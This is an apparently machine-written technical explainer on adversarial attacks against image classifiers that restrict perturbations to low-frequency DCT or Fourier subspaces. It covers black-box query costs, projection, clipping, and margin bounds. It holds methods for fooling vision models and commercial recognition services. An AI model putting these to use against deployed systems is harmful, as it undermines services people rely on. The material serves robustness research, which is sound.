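# Adversarial attacks restricted to low-frequency DCT and Fourier subspaces

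## Background: adversarial images, decision boundaries and black-box access

An adversarial attack on an image classifier slightly changes a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2026 paper, uses the familiar example of a network that labels a photograph of a panda correctly but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found such a copy for every picture they tried.

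Low-frequency adversarial attacks allow only changes that vary slowly across an image, such as broad, soft patches of colour, and rule out pixel-by-pixel speckle. They usually enforce this restriction with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves. The restriction often removes more than 98 per cent of the dimensions an attacker could search, yet it can reduce the number of queries an attack needs. The reason depends on the geometry of the model's decision boundary and on what the attacker can observe.

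### Images as points, labels as regions

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has three values per pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 in total. If each value is a coordinate, the image is a point in a space of d = 150,528 dimensions. With values running from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), all possible images fill a cube with sides of length 1. Its diagonal, from the all-black image to the all-white one, has length √d, or about 388.

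A convolutional network turns such a point into a label using a series of layers. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position, a filter multiplies its weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, which yields a map of where a simple pattern occurs, such as an edge or a spot of colour. The network then applies a nonlinear function, often one that sets negative values to zero, and the next layer runs its own filters over the resulting maps. Some layers also shrink the maps, so that later filters cover more of the picture. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit z_i, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The label is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, typically −log p_y for the correct class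 y. Anyone who has the weights can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is the direction in which a tiny change to the picture raises the loss fastest.

The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest output, and the label can change only there. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of x with f_i(x) − f_j(x) = 0, where f_i is the network's output for class i. This is one equation in d unknowns, so the boundary is a surface of d − 1 dimensions that divides the cube into regions, one or more for each label.

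An adversarial perturbation δ is a vector from the image x to a nearby point x + δ on the other side of a decision boundary. The margin is the length of the shortest such vector. For a linear classifier, if the difference between the top two outputs is w·x + b and no other class's boundary is closer, the margin is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, and the shortest perturbation is parallel to w, perpendicular to the boundary. Deep networks have no such formula. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates the margin by treating the network as linear around the current point, stepping to the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries, and repeating until the label changes.

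A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the margin, since it may have missed a shorter perturbation, and a failed attack gives no bound.

### Measuring the size of a change

Three measures recur in the literature. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared ℓ2 norm divided by the number of values:

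MSE = ‖δ‖₂² / d, and so ‖δ‖₂ = √(d × MSE).

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, count an attack on a 224 × 224 image as successful once its MSE falls below 0.001. This threshold corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of √150.528 ≈ 12.27. Spread evenly, that is a change of about 0.032 per value, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The conversion depends on resolution, so at 299 × 299 pixels the same MSE corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of about 16.4.

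An ℓ∞ limit of ε on an image with d values permits an ℓ2 norm of up to ε√d, reached when every value changes by the full ε. For a 224 × 224 RGB image and ε = 0.05, that is 19.4. A small limit in one norm can therefore allow a large perturbation in another, so results from papers that use different norms need converting before they can be compared.

Szegedy and colleagues needed an average root-mean-square change of only 0.0065 to fool AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which is less than two steps on the 255-step pixel scale. None of these measures reliably reflects what people notice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, call the choice of a similarity measure an open question. The choice matters here because a smooth tint and a fine speckle of equal ℓ2 norm can look quite different.

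### What the attacker can read

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients directly. These attacks take little computation. According to Guo and colleagues, they can need as few as 10 gradients for ResNet, a widely used network, on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most of these experiments.

In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images, called queries, and observe the model's output, as a customer of an online image-recognition service does. Score-based attacks use the model's probabilities or loss, while decision-based attacks, also called hard-label attacks, use only the predicted label. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses a threat model typical of current practice, in which the attacker sees the top label but not the architecture, weights, gradients or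 probabilities.

Real services fall at various points between these settings. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) reports that Google's Cloud Vision service returns scores for only some of its top classes, while photo-tagging apps return labels without scores.

A transfer attack needs few or no queries to the target. The attacker computes a perturbation on a substitute model and uses it against the target. This can work because networks share many of their errors. Szegedy and colleagues found that images built to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data. But transfer is unreliable, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

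An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any label other than the correct one. A targeted attack must produce a label chosen in advance, which is harder because the perturbation must reach one specific class's region of the input space, even if other classes' regions are closer. Rankings should never mix query counts from the two kinds of attack.

### Why black-box search is expensive

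An attacker who adds random noise to a picture typically needs a step about √d times as long as the margin to change the label, where d is the number of dimensions. The boundary is roughly flat close to the picture, so a step of length t in a unit direction v moves the picture towards it by t⟨v, n⟩, where n is the boundary normal, the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary at its point nearest the picture. A random unit vector in d dimensions is almost at right angles to n, and ⟨v, n⟩ is typically about 1/√d in size. Fawzi and colleagues proved the √d scaling for linear classifiers, extended it to boundaries with small enough curvature, and found that deep networks fit the prediction well. At 150,528 dimensions the factor is 388, so with a margin of 1 a random step would have to be as long as the diagonal of the cube.

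Szegedy and colleagues saw the same gap on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced their accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the networks still classified about half of them correctly.

An attacker who can read scores does better by estimating the gradient. Adding a small step h in direction v and comparing the two losses gives

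(L(x + hv) − L(x)) / h ≈ ⟨∇L(x), v⟩,

which is the gradient's component along v. Recovering the whole gradient this way takes one query per dimension plus one for the starting point. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, work this out for Inception-v3, a network that takes 299 × 299 pictures: 268,204 queries for a single gradient. Chen and colleagues evaluate the model on both sides of each pixel value, which doubles the figure to 536,406, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of gradient steps. Their own attack avoids the full cost by updating a small batch of coordinates at a time.

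A rough estimate of the gradient is often enough to fool a classifier. *Prior Convictions* reports that a single ℓ∞ step of ε = 0.05 fooled the classifier on more than 60 per cent of images, using a gradient in which only a random 20 per cent of the signs were set correctly and the rest were guessed. Most attacks therefore estimate the gradient by sampling. Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues brought to this problem, queries the model at random offsets from the current image and averages the offsets, weighted by the resulting scores.

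In d dimensions, the components along k random directions capture on average k/d of the gradient's squared length, so 1,000 directions in 150,528 dimensions capture only about 0.7 per cent. *Prior Convictions* proves that, for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient, the standard least-squares estimate is the best available and NES nearly matches it. To use far fewer queries, an attacker must know in advance where the gradient is likely to lie. The paper exploits the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar gradient values, which is similar to a preference for low frequencies.

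An attacker who sees only labels cannot compare losses. The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, starts from a heavily altered picture that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original by random steps, keeping only those that preserve the wrong label. On ResNet-50 it made 1.2 million queries per picture before it converged, while DeepFool, which has access to gradients, needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the network. Far fewer queries are enough if the change only has to be hard to notice.

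| Attack on an ImageNet model | Attacker reads | Goal | Queries per picture | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, capped at 10,000 queries | loss | untargeted | 1,735 (mean of successes; 22.2% failed) | *Prior Convictions* |
| NES | all probabilities | targeted | 11,550 (median) | Ilyas and colleagues |
| NES variant | top label and its probability | targeted | 49,624 (median) | Ilyas and colleagues |
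| NES variant | top label only | targeted | 2.7 million (median) | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Boundary Attack, run to convergence | top label only | untargeted | 1.2 million (mean) | Brendel and colleagues |

Query counts vary widely because the tasks differ in goal, limit on perturbation size and stopping rule. Guo and colleagues reported that attacks on ResNet models around 2018 generally took on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 queries. One commercial service then charged $2.40 per thousand queries, according to Ilyas and colleagues, so attacking a single image would have cost roughly $24 to $240. Decision-based attacks still often need up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

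Counting queries also assumes that all of them are equally troublesome for the attacker. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) argues instead that queries that land in a particular class can be more troublesome than the rest. One attack designed to avoid them makes about ten million queries for every thousand troublesome ones.

### Defences and the belief in high-frequency noise

Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to attack by training it on perturbed images. At each training step, an attack searches within a fixed size limit for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expressed this as the min-max problem min_θ E[max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)], where θ is the network's weights and δ is the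 perturbation. The paper's network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46 per cent accuracy against a strong white-box attack.

Another kind of defence needs less computation. It leaves the network unchanged and processes the image before classification. JPEG compression was an early candidate because it discards high-frequency detail that people barely notice. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed it on the reasoning that people also fail to notice adversarial changes, so compression might remove them too. *Shield* (2018) stated explicitly that attacks "tend to introduce more high frequency components", which JPEG can remove. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributed most of the recovered accuracy to the suppression of high frequencies. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) still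 described it as "natural to believe" that adversarial perturbations leave the low frequencies unchanged.

*Guessing Smart* (2018) notes that most attack methods of the time produced high-frequency perturbations, and Guo and colleagues agree that unrestricted searches almost always end in such perturbations. This pattern may reflect the search methods more than the classifiers. Only a quarter of an image's dimensions lie in the lower half of the frequency range along both axes, so a method that draws random directions from the full space will produce mostly high-frequency noise, whatever the network responds to.

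Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, call the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency a "common misconception" and trace it to two sources. People assumed that a change they could not see must be high-frequency, and the early success of blurring and JPEG as defences seemed to confirm this, although most of those experiments used CIFAR-10 and the defences held up poorly on larger datasets. They also point out that filtering out low frequencies to see whether an attack survives removes much of what identifies the object, so a drop in accuracy would prove little. Their measurements suggest that the frequencies involved depend on the dataset. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) still treats the relation between perturbations and frequency as uncertain.

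Sharma, Ding and Brubaker concluded in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) that the apparent robustness of leading ImageNet defences depended on attackers using high frequencies. Guo and colleagues had started from the guess that networks trained on natural photographs are especially sensitive to low frequencies, because these carry most of a photograph's recognisable content, which is why JPEG can discard the rest. If so, an attacker with few queries should search the low frequencies first.

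## What a low-frequency subspace is

Most papers define a low-frequency perturbation as one whose discrete cosine transform (DCT) coefficients are zero for all but the lowest-frequency cosine waves. These perturbations form a linear subspace, because adding two of them or scaling one gives another perturbation in which the same coefficients are zero.

### The discrete cosine transform

Take one colour channel of a square image with N pixels per side, and let X_{i,j} be the value in row i and column j, both counted from 0. The DCT converts these N² values into N² coefficients:

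V_{m,n} = α_m α_n Σ_i Σ_j X_{i,j} cos(π(2i + 1)m / 2N) cos(π(2j + 1)n / 2N),

where α_0 = √(1/N), α_k = √(2/N) for k ≥ 1, and every index runs from 0 to N − 1. Each V_{m,n} gives the strength of one fixed pattern, a cosine wave running down the image multiplied by another running across it. The inverse transform adds the patterns up again:

X_{i,j} = Σ_m Σ_n α_m α_n V_{m,n} cos(π(2i + 1)m / 2N) cos(π(2j + 1)n / 2N).

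*RobPI* (2026) gives both formulas with these indices. The paper is about private inference, in which a client and a server run a model without showing each other their data. For colour images, attackers transform each channel separately.

The indices count half-cycles. The pattern for m = 1, n = 0 goes through half a wave from top to bottom, so it brightens the top of the image and darkens the bottom. V_{0,0} is N times the channel's average value, and changing it alone shifts every pixel in the channel by the same amount.

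The factors α make the transform preserve length. Collect the waves in a matrix C with entries C_{m,i} = α_m cos(π(2i + 1)m / 2N), so that V = C X Cᵀ. The squared cosines of a wave sum to N/2 over the N pixels (to N for the constant wave), and α_m scales that sum to 1. The products of two different waves sum to zero. The rows of C therefore have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, which means CᵀC = I, and

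‖V‖₂² = trace(VᵀV) = trace(C XᵀCᵀC X Cᵀ) = trace(XᵀX) = ‖X‖₂².

*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) writes the transform as a single matrix Ψ with ΨΨᵀ = I and relies on the same property.

An attacker can thus control the ℓ2 size of a perturbation by working only with its coefficients. Because the waves are orthogonal, their squared lengths add. The attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) changes one wave at a time by a fixed step ε, so after T steps the perturbation's ℓ2 length is at most √T × ε. With the paper's ε of 0.2, the length after a thousand steps is at most about 6.3.

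### The ratio r and the number of dimensions

The low-frequency subspace with ratio r contains every perturbation whose DCT coefficients are zero outside the top-left rN × rN square of V. It has 3(rN)² dimensions for a colour image, a share r² of the total. At N = 224:

| Ratio r | Coefficients kept | Dimensions | Share of all dimensions | Shortest wave along an axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 100% | 2.0 pixels |
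| 1/2 | 3 × 112 × 112 | 37,632 | 25% | 4.0 pixels |
| 1/8 | 3 × 28 × 28 | 2,352 | 1.56% | 16.6 pixels |
| 1/16 | 3 × 14 × 14 | 588 | 0.39% | 34.5 pixels |
| 1/32 | 3 × 7 × 7 | 147 | 0.10% | 74.7 pixels |

Wave m completes m half-cycles over N pixels, so its period is 2N/m pixels. The last column follows from this period at the highest index kept, rN − 1.

Papers use "low-frequency" for subspaces of very different sizes, often given by r, the fraction of frequencies kept along each axis. Guo and colleagues' decision-based attack varies r between 1/4 and 1/32 from image to image, while their score-based attack fixes it at 1/2, which still leaves 37,632 dimensions. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) uses 28 waves per axis, which gives 2,352 parameters. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* uses 299-pixel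 images and reports the side n of the retained square instead of a ratio. Its n = 128 corresponds to r ≈ 0.43 and keeps 18.3 per cent of the coefficients.

Notation varies too. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a decision-based attack, uses r for the reduction factor, so its r = 8 corresponds to r = 1/8 here. Some papers number the kept coefficients from 1 although their sums start at 0. Read literally, that would exclude the even tint and every wave that is constant along one axis, but the dimension counts show that these papers mean the top-left square.

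Attack papers mostly keep a square block of coefficients, but other shapes are possible. The square's highest-frequency corner holds patterns that oscillate fast in both directions, with a diagonal period about 1.4 times shorter than the period in the table's last column. *ZORRO* (2025), which uses the DCT to detect poisoned model updates, instead keeps a triangle of coefficients whose two indices add up to less than N/2, about half as many as in the square with the same sides.

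### The Fourier version

The discrete Fourier transform uses complex exponentials in place of cosines. Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, scale it so that it also preserves length:

F_{u,v} = (1/N) Σ_j Σ_k X_{j,k} exp(−2πi(uj + vk)/N),

where i is now the square root of −1 and (j, k) is the pixel's position. The inverse has the same form with a plus sign in the exponent. The size of F_{u,v} is the strength of a wave with u cycles down the image and v across, and its complex angle gives the wave's phase, which fixes where the crests fall. The DCT needs no complex numbers, and *ZORRO* names this as one reason to prefer it.

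The Fourier transform of an N × N image channel has N² complex coefficients, which contain 2N² real numbers, twice as many as the channel has pixels. Half are redundant because the pixels are real. Reversing the signs of u and v turns each exponential into its complex conjugate, so F_{−u,−v} is always the conjugate of F_{u,v}. The indices wrap around, so −u is the same as N − u, and the low frequencies lie in all four corners of the array. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, shift them to the centre and keep a centred square. If the square holds the frequencies from −K to K along each axis and its coefficients satisfy the conjugate symmetry, it describes a space of real images with (2K + 1)² dimensions per channel. For K = 13, a colour image has 2,187 dimensions, close to the 2,352 dimensions of the DCT subspace at r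 = 1/8.

Keeping only the top-left square of Fourier coefficients, as one would with the DCT, breaks the conjugate symmetry that makes pixel values real. Shukla and colleagues define their subspace this way, and under their formulas the inverse transform yields complex pixel values. Taking the real part gives a usable image, but it reduces the perturbation's L2 norm by a factor of about √2 and leaves out all waves that slope along one of the two diagonals.

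The two transforms also differ at the image's borders. Fourier waves repeat with period N, so a perturbation built from a few of them must have nearly the same value at the left edge as at the right. The DCT corresponds to an image reflected at its borders, so the two edges can differ. For a tint that brightens steadily from left to right across a large image, the slowest cosine alone contains about 98.6 per cent of the squared length (once the average is removed). The slowest Fourier frequency contains about 61 per cent, because faster waves are needed to represent the jump at the border. The reflection also makes every cosine wave peak or bottom out at the borders, so random DCT noise with r = 1/8 is nearly twice as strong in the corners as in the middle, while random Fourier noise is equally strong everywhere.

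When r is 1/8 or larger, these differences affect a strip near the edges, and the two transforms give much the same smooth patches elsewhere. The differences matter more at r = 1/32, where every wave is long enough for the borders to affect a large part of it.

### Sampling and projection

A black-box attack has to sample random perturbations from the low-frequency subspace. Guo and colleagues fill the top-left square of a coefficient matrix with random numbers, usually Gaussian, set the rest to zero, and apply the inverse DCT. Because the transform preserves length, 2,352 standard Gaussian coefficients give a perturbation of length about √2,352 ≈ 48.5, which the attacker then scales to the intended size. With r = 1, the procedure is the same as adding Gaussian noise directly to the pixels, because a length-preserving change of basis doesn't change the distribution of Gaussian noise.

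Li and colleagues generalize this operation to any subspace. They take n orthonormal basis vectors as the columns of a matrix W, draw a random unit vector v with n entries, and use Wv as the perturbation. For the low-frequency subspace, each column is the inverse transform of a single kept coefficient, with all others set to zero.

A white-box attack projects its gradient g onto the subspace S by taking the DCT, dropping the coefficients outside the square and inverting. The result, P_S g, is the vector in S closest to g. Since the transform preserves length, ‖P_S g‖² is the sum of the squares of the kept coefficients. The same sum for the boundary normal n gives the captured share ‖P_S n‖². Guo and colleagues also show that an attacker can skip inverting the gradient. If the perturbation is the inverse DCT of a small set of coefficients, the gradient with respect to those coefficients is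 the DCT of the pixel gradient without its high frequencies, so any gradient method can run directly on the 2,352 coefficients.

A score-based attack that samples its probe directions from S can recover only the projected gradient P_S g, however many queries it makes. Each probe along a direction u in S measures ⟨g, u⟩, which equals ⟨P_S g, u⟩ because the part of g outside S is orthogonal to u.

### A 4 × 4 example

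A 4 × 4 pixel patch in one channel has 16 DCT coefficients. With r = 1/2, the subspace keeps four of them: V_{0,0}, V_{0,1}, V_{1,0} and V_{1,1}.

Suppose the random draw gives coefficients of 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0, in that order. The inverse DCT turns them into a tint that falls from 0.115 in the bottom-left corner to 0.05 along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and to −0.015 in the top-right corner. The tint's length is √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.245, the same as that of the coefficients.

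A gradient that is 1 in the two left columns and −1 in the two right ones has a squared length of 16. Its only non-zero coefficients are V_{0,1} ≈ 3.70 and V_{0,3} ≈ −1.53, whose squares, 13.66 and 2.34, again add up to 16. Projecting the gradient onto the subspace drops V_{0,3} and keeps 85.4 per cent of the squared length. For a checkerboard of 1 and −1, the same four coefficients hold only 2.1 per cent of the squared length.

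All four rows of the striped gradient are identical, so the table shows just one as it goes through the projection and then the two operations that ℓ∞ attacks add.

| Stage | Values in each row | Squared length inside the subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 85.4% |
| After projection | 1.21, 0.5, −0.5, −1.21 | 100% |
| Projected, then clipped to ±1 | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 | 99.5% |
| Projected, then reduced to signs | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 85.4% |

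Taking signs here undoes the projection completely.

### Blurring, resizing and other ways to make smooth perturbations

Gaussian blurring weakens high frequencies without removing them. A blur of width σ multiplies a wave of f cycles per pixel by exp(−2π²σ²f²), so with σ = 2 pixels a wave with a 16-pixel period keeps 73 per cent of its amplitude and one with a 4-pixel period keeps 0.7 per cent. Blurring a second time changes the image again, whereas repeating a projection has no effect. *LPF-Defense* (2022), which filters 3D point clouds, similarly distinguishes a box filter, which discards all frequencies above a cut-off, from a Gaussian filter, which only reweights them.

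Enlarging a coarse grid of values to full image size also produces a subspace, but not quite the same one as the low-frequency DCT subspace. Li and colleagues offer bilinear enlargement of a random grid, which blends smoothly between neighbouring points, as an alternative to the DCT. Shukla and colleagues use nearest-neighbour enlargement, which copies each value into a flat square block. A 28 × 28 grid enlarged to 224 × 224 has 2,352 dimensions in colour, as many as the DCT subspace at r = 1/8. However, the flat blocks have sharp edges, which need high frequencies. If the grid values are random and the image's borders are ignored, only about 60 per cent of the block pattern's squared length lies inside the DCT subspace, compared with about 90 per cent for the bilinear pattern.

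*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* repeated its attacks with Gaussian smoothing and with bilinear resizing and found the same trends as with a DCT mask, so for some purposes the choice among these methods hardly matters.

The DCT can also be applied to small blocks of an image, as in JPEG, which uses blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. Each coefficient then describes one block instead of the whole image. *AdvSplat* (2026), an attack on models that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs, changes only the lowest s × s coefficients of every block, which gives it finer control over individual regions. Neighbouring blocks can still differ sharply at their shared edge, so a perturbation that is low-frequency in each block may contain high frequencies across the image. With 8 × 8 blocks and s = 1, the attacker can change only the average of each block, which gives the same subspace as nearest-neighbour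 enlargement by a factor of 8. The slowest non-constant wave in a JPEG block has a period of 16 pixels, slightly shorter than that of the fastest axis-aligned wave in the whole-image subspace at r = 1/8.

Perlin noise comes from computer graphics, where it is used to draw natural-looking textures. It interpolates smoothly between random slopes placed on a coarse grid. *Guessing Smart* generates each new pattern by reshuffling a table of 256 numbers and uses these patterns in place of Gaussian noise in the Boundary Attack. The samples concentrate in low-frequency directions, but their remaining coefficients are not set to zero, so Perlin noise favors low frequencies without confining the attack to a subspace. According to the paper, the patterns should look very similar to DCT noise.

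Unlike a low-frequency subspace, a random subspace of fixed dimension is not biased toward smooth patterns. With 2,352 of the 150,528 dimensions, it captures on average only 1.56 per cent of a gradient's squared length, so a low-frequency subspace of the same size helps only if it captures more.

Shukla and colleagues compared low-frequency and random subspaces of equal dimension using a decision-based attack on ResNet-50, with up to 1,000 queries and a maximum ℓ2 perturbation size of 20. The attack succeeded on 64.4 per cent of images when it searched 972 low-frequency cosine directions, 63.7 per cent with sine directions, and 33.3 per cent with 972 random Gaussian vectors. The test covers only one network and one generous size limit, but the number of dimensions cannot explain the gap between cosine and random directions because it was the same for both.

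Perturbing along a single wave needs no search through a subspace. Yin and colleagues add one Fourier wave of fixed norm with a random sign, measure the error rate, and repeat for each frequency to map the model's sensitivity. Each entry in the map tests one direction, and a network may be robust to every wave separately but fail on a well-chosen mixture. *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (2021) also uses one sine wave but tunes its frequency, direction and starting phase. Those perturbations do not form a linear subspace, because the sum of two sine waves with different frequencies is not a sine wave.

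### How clipping and sign steps let high frequencies back in

Many attacks enforce an ℓ∞ limit by clipping any pixel change larger than ε back to ε. Clipping acts on each pixel separately and flattens the crests of the waves, creating corners that can't be represented without higher frequencies. Sign steps, which move every pixel up or down by the same amount, distort the pattern more, turning smooth variation into flat patches with abrupt edges.

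How much of the perturbation leaves the subspace depends on how much the limit changes it. In the 4 × 4 example, clipping only the outer columns moved 0.5 per cent of the squared length out of the subspace, and taking signs moved 14.6 per cent. For random Gaussian noise from the Fourier subspace, the signs keep on average at least 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of their squared length inside it, so on average at most about 36 per cent ends up at higher frequencies.

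This happens in Guo and colleagues' low-frequency version of NES. They argue that the perturbation is low-frequency because every sampled direction is, but the attack also clips each pixel change to ±0.03, and the clipped result no longer lies exactly in the subspace. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* applies its mask during the optimisation and again afterwards. This returns the perturbation to the subspace but can push some pixels past the limit again. In the 4 × 4 example, projecting the signs raises the largest change from 1 to 1.21. Scaling down the whole perturbation until its largest change equals ε satisfies both conditions but reduces its ℓ2 length.

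An attacker can also choose the subspace to suit the norm. Nearest-neighbour enlargement, which produces block patterns, leaves the largest absolute value unchanged, while the inverse Fourier transform preserves the ℓ2 length. Shukla and colleagues tested both on ResNet-50. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the block patterns succeeded on 67.5 per cent of images and the Fourier patterns on 59.2 per cent. With an ℓ2 limit of 20, the block patterns succeeded on 59.5 per cent and the Fourier patterns on 66.7 per cent. They suggest that the preserved norm may explain the reversal. The block patterns, which did better under the ℓ∞ limit in this test, have sharp edges and are therefore less strictly low-frequency.

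Even an ℓ2 attack does not stay entirely inside the subspace. Pixel values must remain between 0 and 1, so any part of the perturbation that would brighten a white sky is lost. Saving the image with 256 brightness levels adds rounding errors with a total length of about 0.44 at 224 × 224 pixels, which is negligible beside a perturbation of length 12 but not beside one of length 1. An attacker can measure how low-frequency the finished perturbation is, without querying the model, by subtracting the original image from the altered one, taking the DCT of the difference and adding up the squared coefficients inside the rN × rN square.

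## How far the boundary is when only some directions are allowed

An attacker restricted to low-frequency perturbations usually needs a longer one, because the shortest perturbation that changes the label almost never lies exactly in the subspace S. The margin within S, written D_S below, is at least as large as the full margin D. If the decision boundary is flat, the ratio of D_S to D depends only on the captured share ‖P_S n‖².

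### The projection formula

Suppose the boundary near an image is a flat surface at distance D, and let the unit normal n point across it. A perturbation v reaches the surface when ⟨v, n⟩ = D. If v lies in S, only the projected normal counts, so ⟨v, n⟩ = ⟨v, P_S n⟩. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

D = ⟨v, P_S n⟩ ≤ ‖v‖ ‖P_S n‖, and therefore ‖v‖ ≥ D / ‖P_S n‖.

The shortest choice points along P_S n, namely v = D P_S n / ‖P_S n‖², and it meets the bound exactly:

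D_S = D / ‖P_S n‖.

Fawzi and colleagues start from the same formula for linear classifiers, where n is parallel to the difference between two classes' weight vectors.

If the boundary normal n were the striped gradient from the 4 × 4 example, which has 85.4 per cent of its squared length in the subspace S, the low-frequency margin would be 1.08 times the full margin. If n were the checkerboard gradient, which has 2.1 per cent of its squared length in S, the low-frequency margin would be 6.9 times the full margin. If n is perpendicular to S, no perturbation in S changes the label, whatever its length.

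With a limit on perturbation length, the formula works as a discount. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, show that for a linear classifier an attacker confined to S with a limit of ε can fool at least the fraction of images whose full margin is below ε‖P_S n‖. They call a subspace "adversarially viable" if ‖P_S n‖ exceeds a fixed value α on most images. (They use the gradient direction at the image in place of the boundary normal. The two coincide when the boundary is flat.)

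They also prove a weaker guarantee for curved boundaries. It assumes that the gradient has length at least β on most images and changes by at most L per unit of distance. The discounted limit is then αε/2 instead of αε, and the result holds only for ε up to αβ/L. Beyond that distance, an attacker confined to S may never reach the other class. For example, if that class fills a ball, all the directions in S may miss it.

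A fixed subspace can be viable for many images only if their normals have directions in common. The subspace of a given dimension that captures the largest share of the normal, averaged over images, is spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the average of n nᵀ. Finding it requires gradients from many images, whereas choosing a low-frequency subspace requires none. Dohmatob and colleagues tested their bounds with random subspaces and gradient eigenvectors, on small networks using simulated data and handwritten 0s and 8s. How much of the normal a low-frequency subspace captures for photographs has to be measured separately.

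### A random subspace as the baseline

Since a random subspace with m of the d dimensions captures a share m/d on average, the projection formula suggests D_S ≈ √(d/m) × D, which for m = 1 is the √d rule for random noise. Fawzi and colleagues prove how closely this holds. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace gives the same distribution of lengths as projecting a random unit vector onto its first m coordinates, and for large m that squared length is nearly always close to m/d. For a linear classifier with K classes, they show that

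√ζ₁ √(d/m) D ≤ D_S ≤ √ζ₂ √(d/m) D

with probability at least 1 − 2(K + 1)η, where η is a small number the user picks and

ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/η)/m) + 2 ln(1/η)/m),

ζ₂ = 1 / max(η^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − η^(2/m)))).

Both constants approach 1 as m grows. For 1,000 classes, η = 10⁻⁵ and a random subspace of 2,352 dimensions (the size of the low-frequency subspace at r = 1/8), D_S is between 7.5 and 8.6 times D with probability of at least 98 per cent. The simple estimate is √64 = 8 times D.

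Real boundaries curve, and the theorem for nonlinear classifiers limits how much. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side, and use the smaller of the two sides' radii. The curvature κ is one over the smallest such radius anywhere on that boundary. The theorem requires

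κD ≤ 0.2 m / (ζ₂ d),

and in return the bounds above hold with the lower one multiplied by 0.875 and the upper one by 1.45, with slightly lower probability. The condition covers only boundaries with classes close enough to matter, and it permits sharp corners where two boundaries meet.

The condition contains the factor m/d because an attacker confined to a random subspace must travel farther to reach the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the attacker moves about D√(d/m), almost all of it parallel to the boundary. Over a distance a along its tangent plane, a surface with curvature κ departs from that plane by about κa²/2, which here is κD²d/(2m). The condition limits this departure to at most a tenth of the margin D. At m/d = 1/64, the boundary's radius of curvature must therefore be more than 320 times the margin.

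Fawzi and colleagues measured the ratio D_S / D on 1,000 images per network, with a new random subspace for each image, and divided it by the predicted √(d/m), so a perfect prediction gives 1. On VGG-F and VGG-19, two convolutional networks for ImageNet, the average was 1.03 at m/d = 1/64 and 1.04 at 1/100, with standard deviations of at most 0.08. The worst average was 1.10, for a small CIFAR-10 network at 1/100. They used a search similar to DeepFool, so both lengths in each ratio are upper bounds on the true margins. They didn't estimate κ itself, which is hard in so many dimensions, but their two-dimensional cross-sections of the boundary look nearly flat except at the corners.

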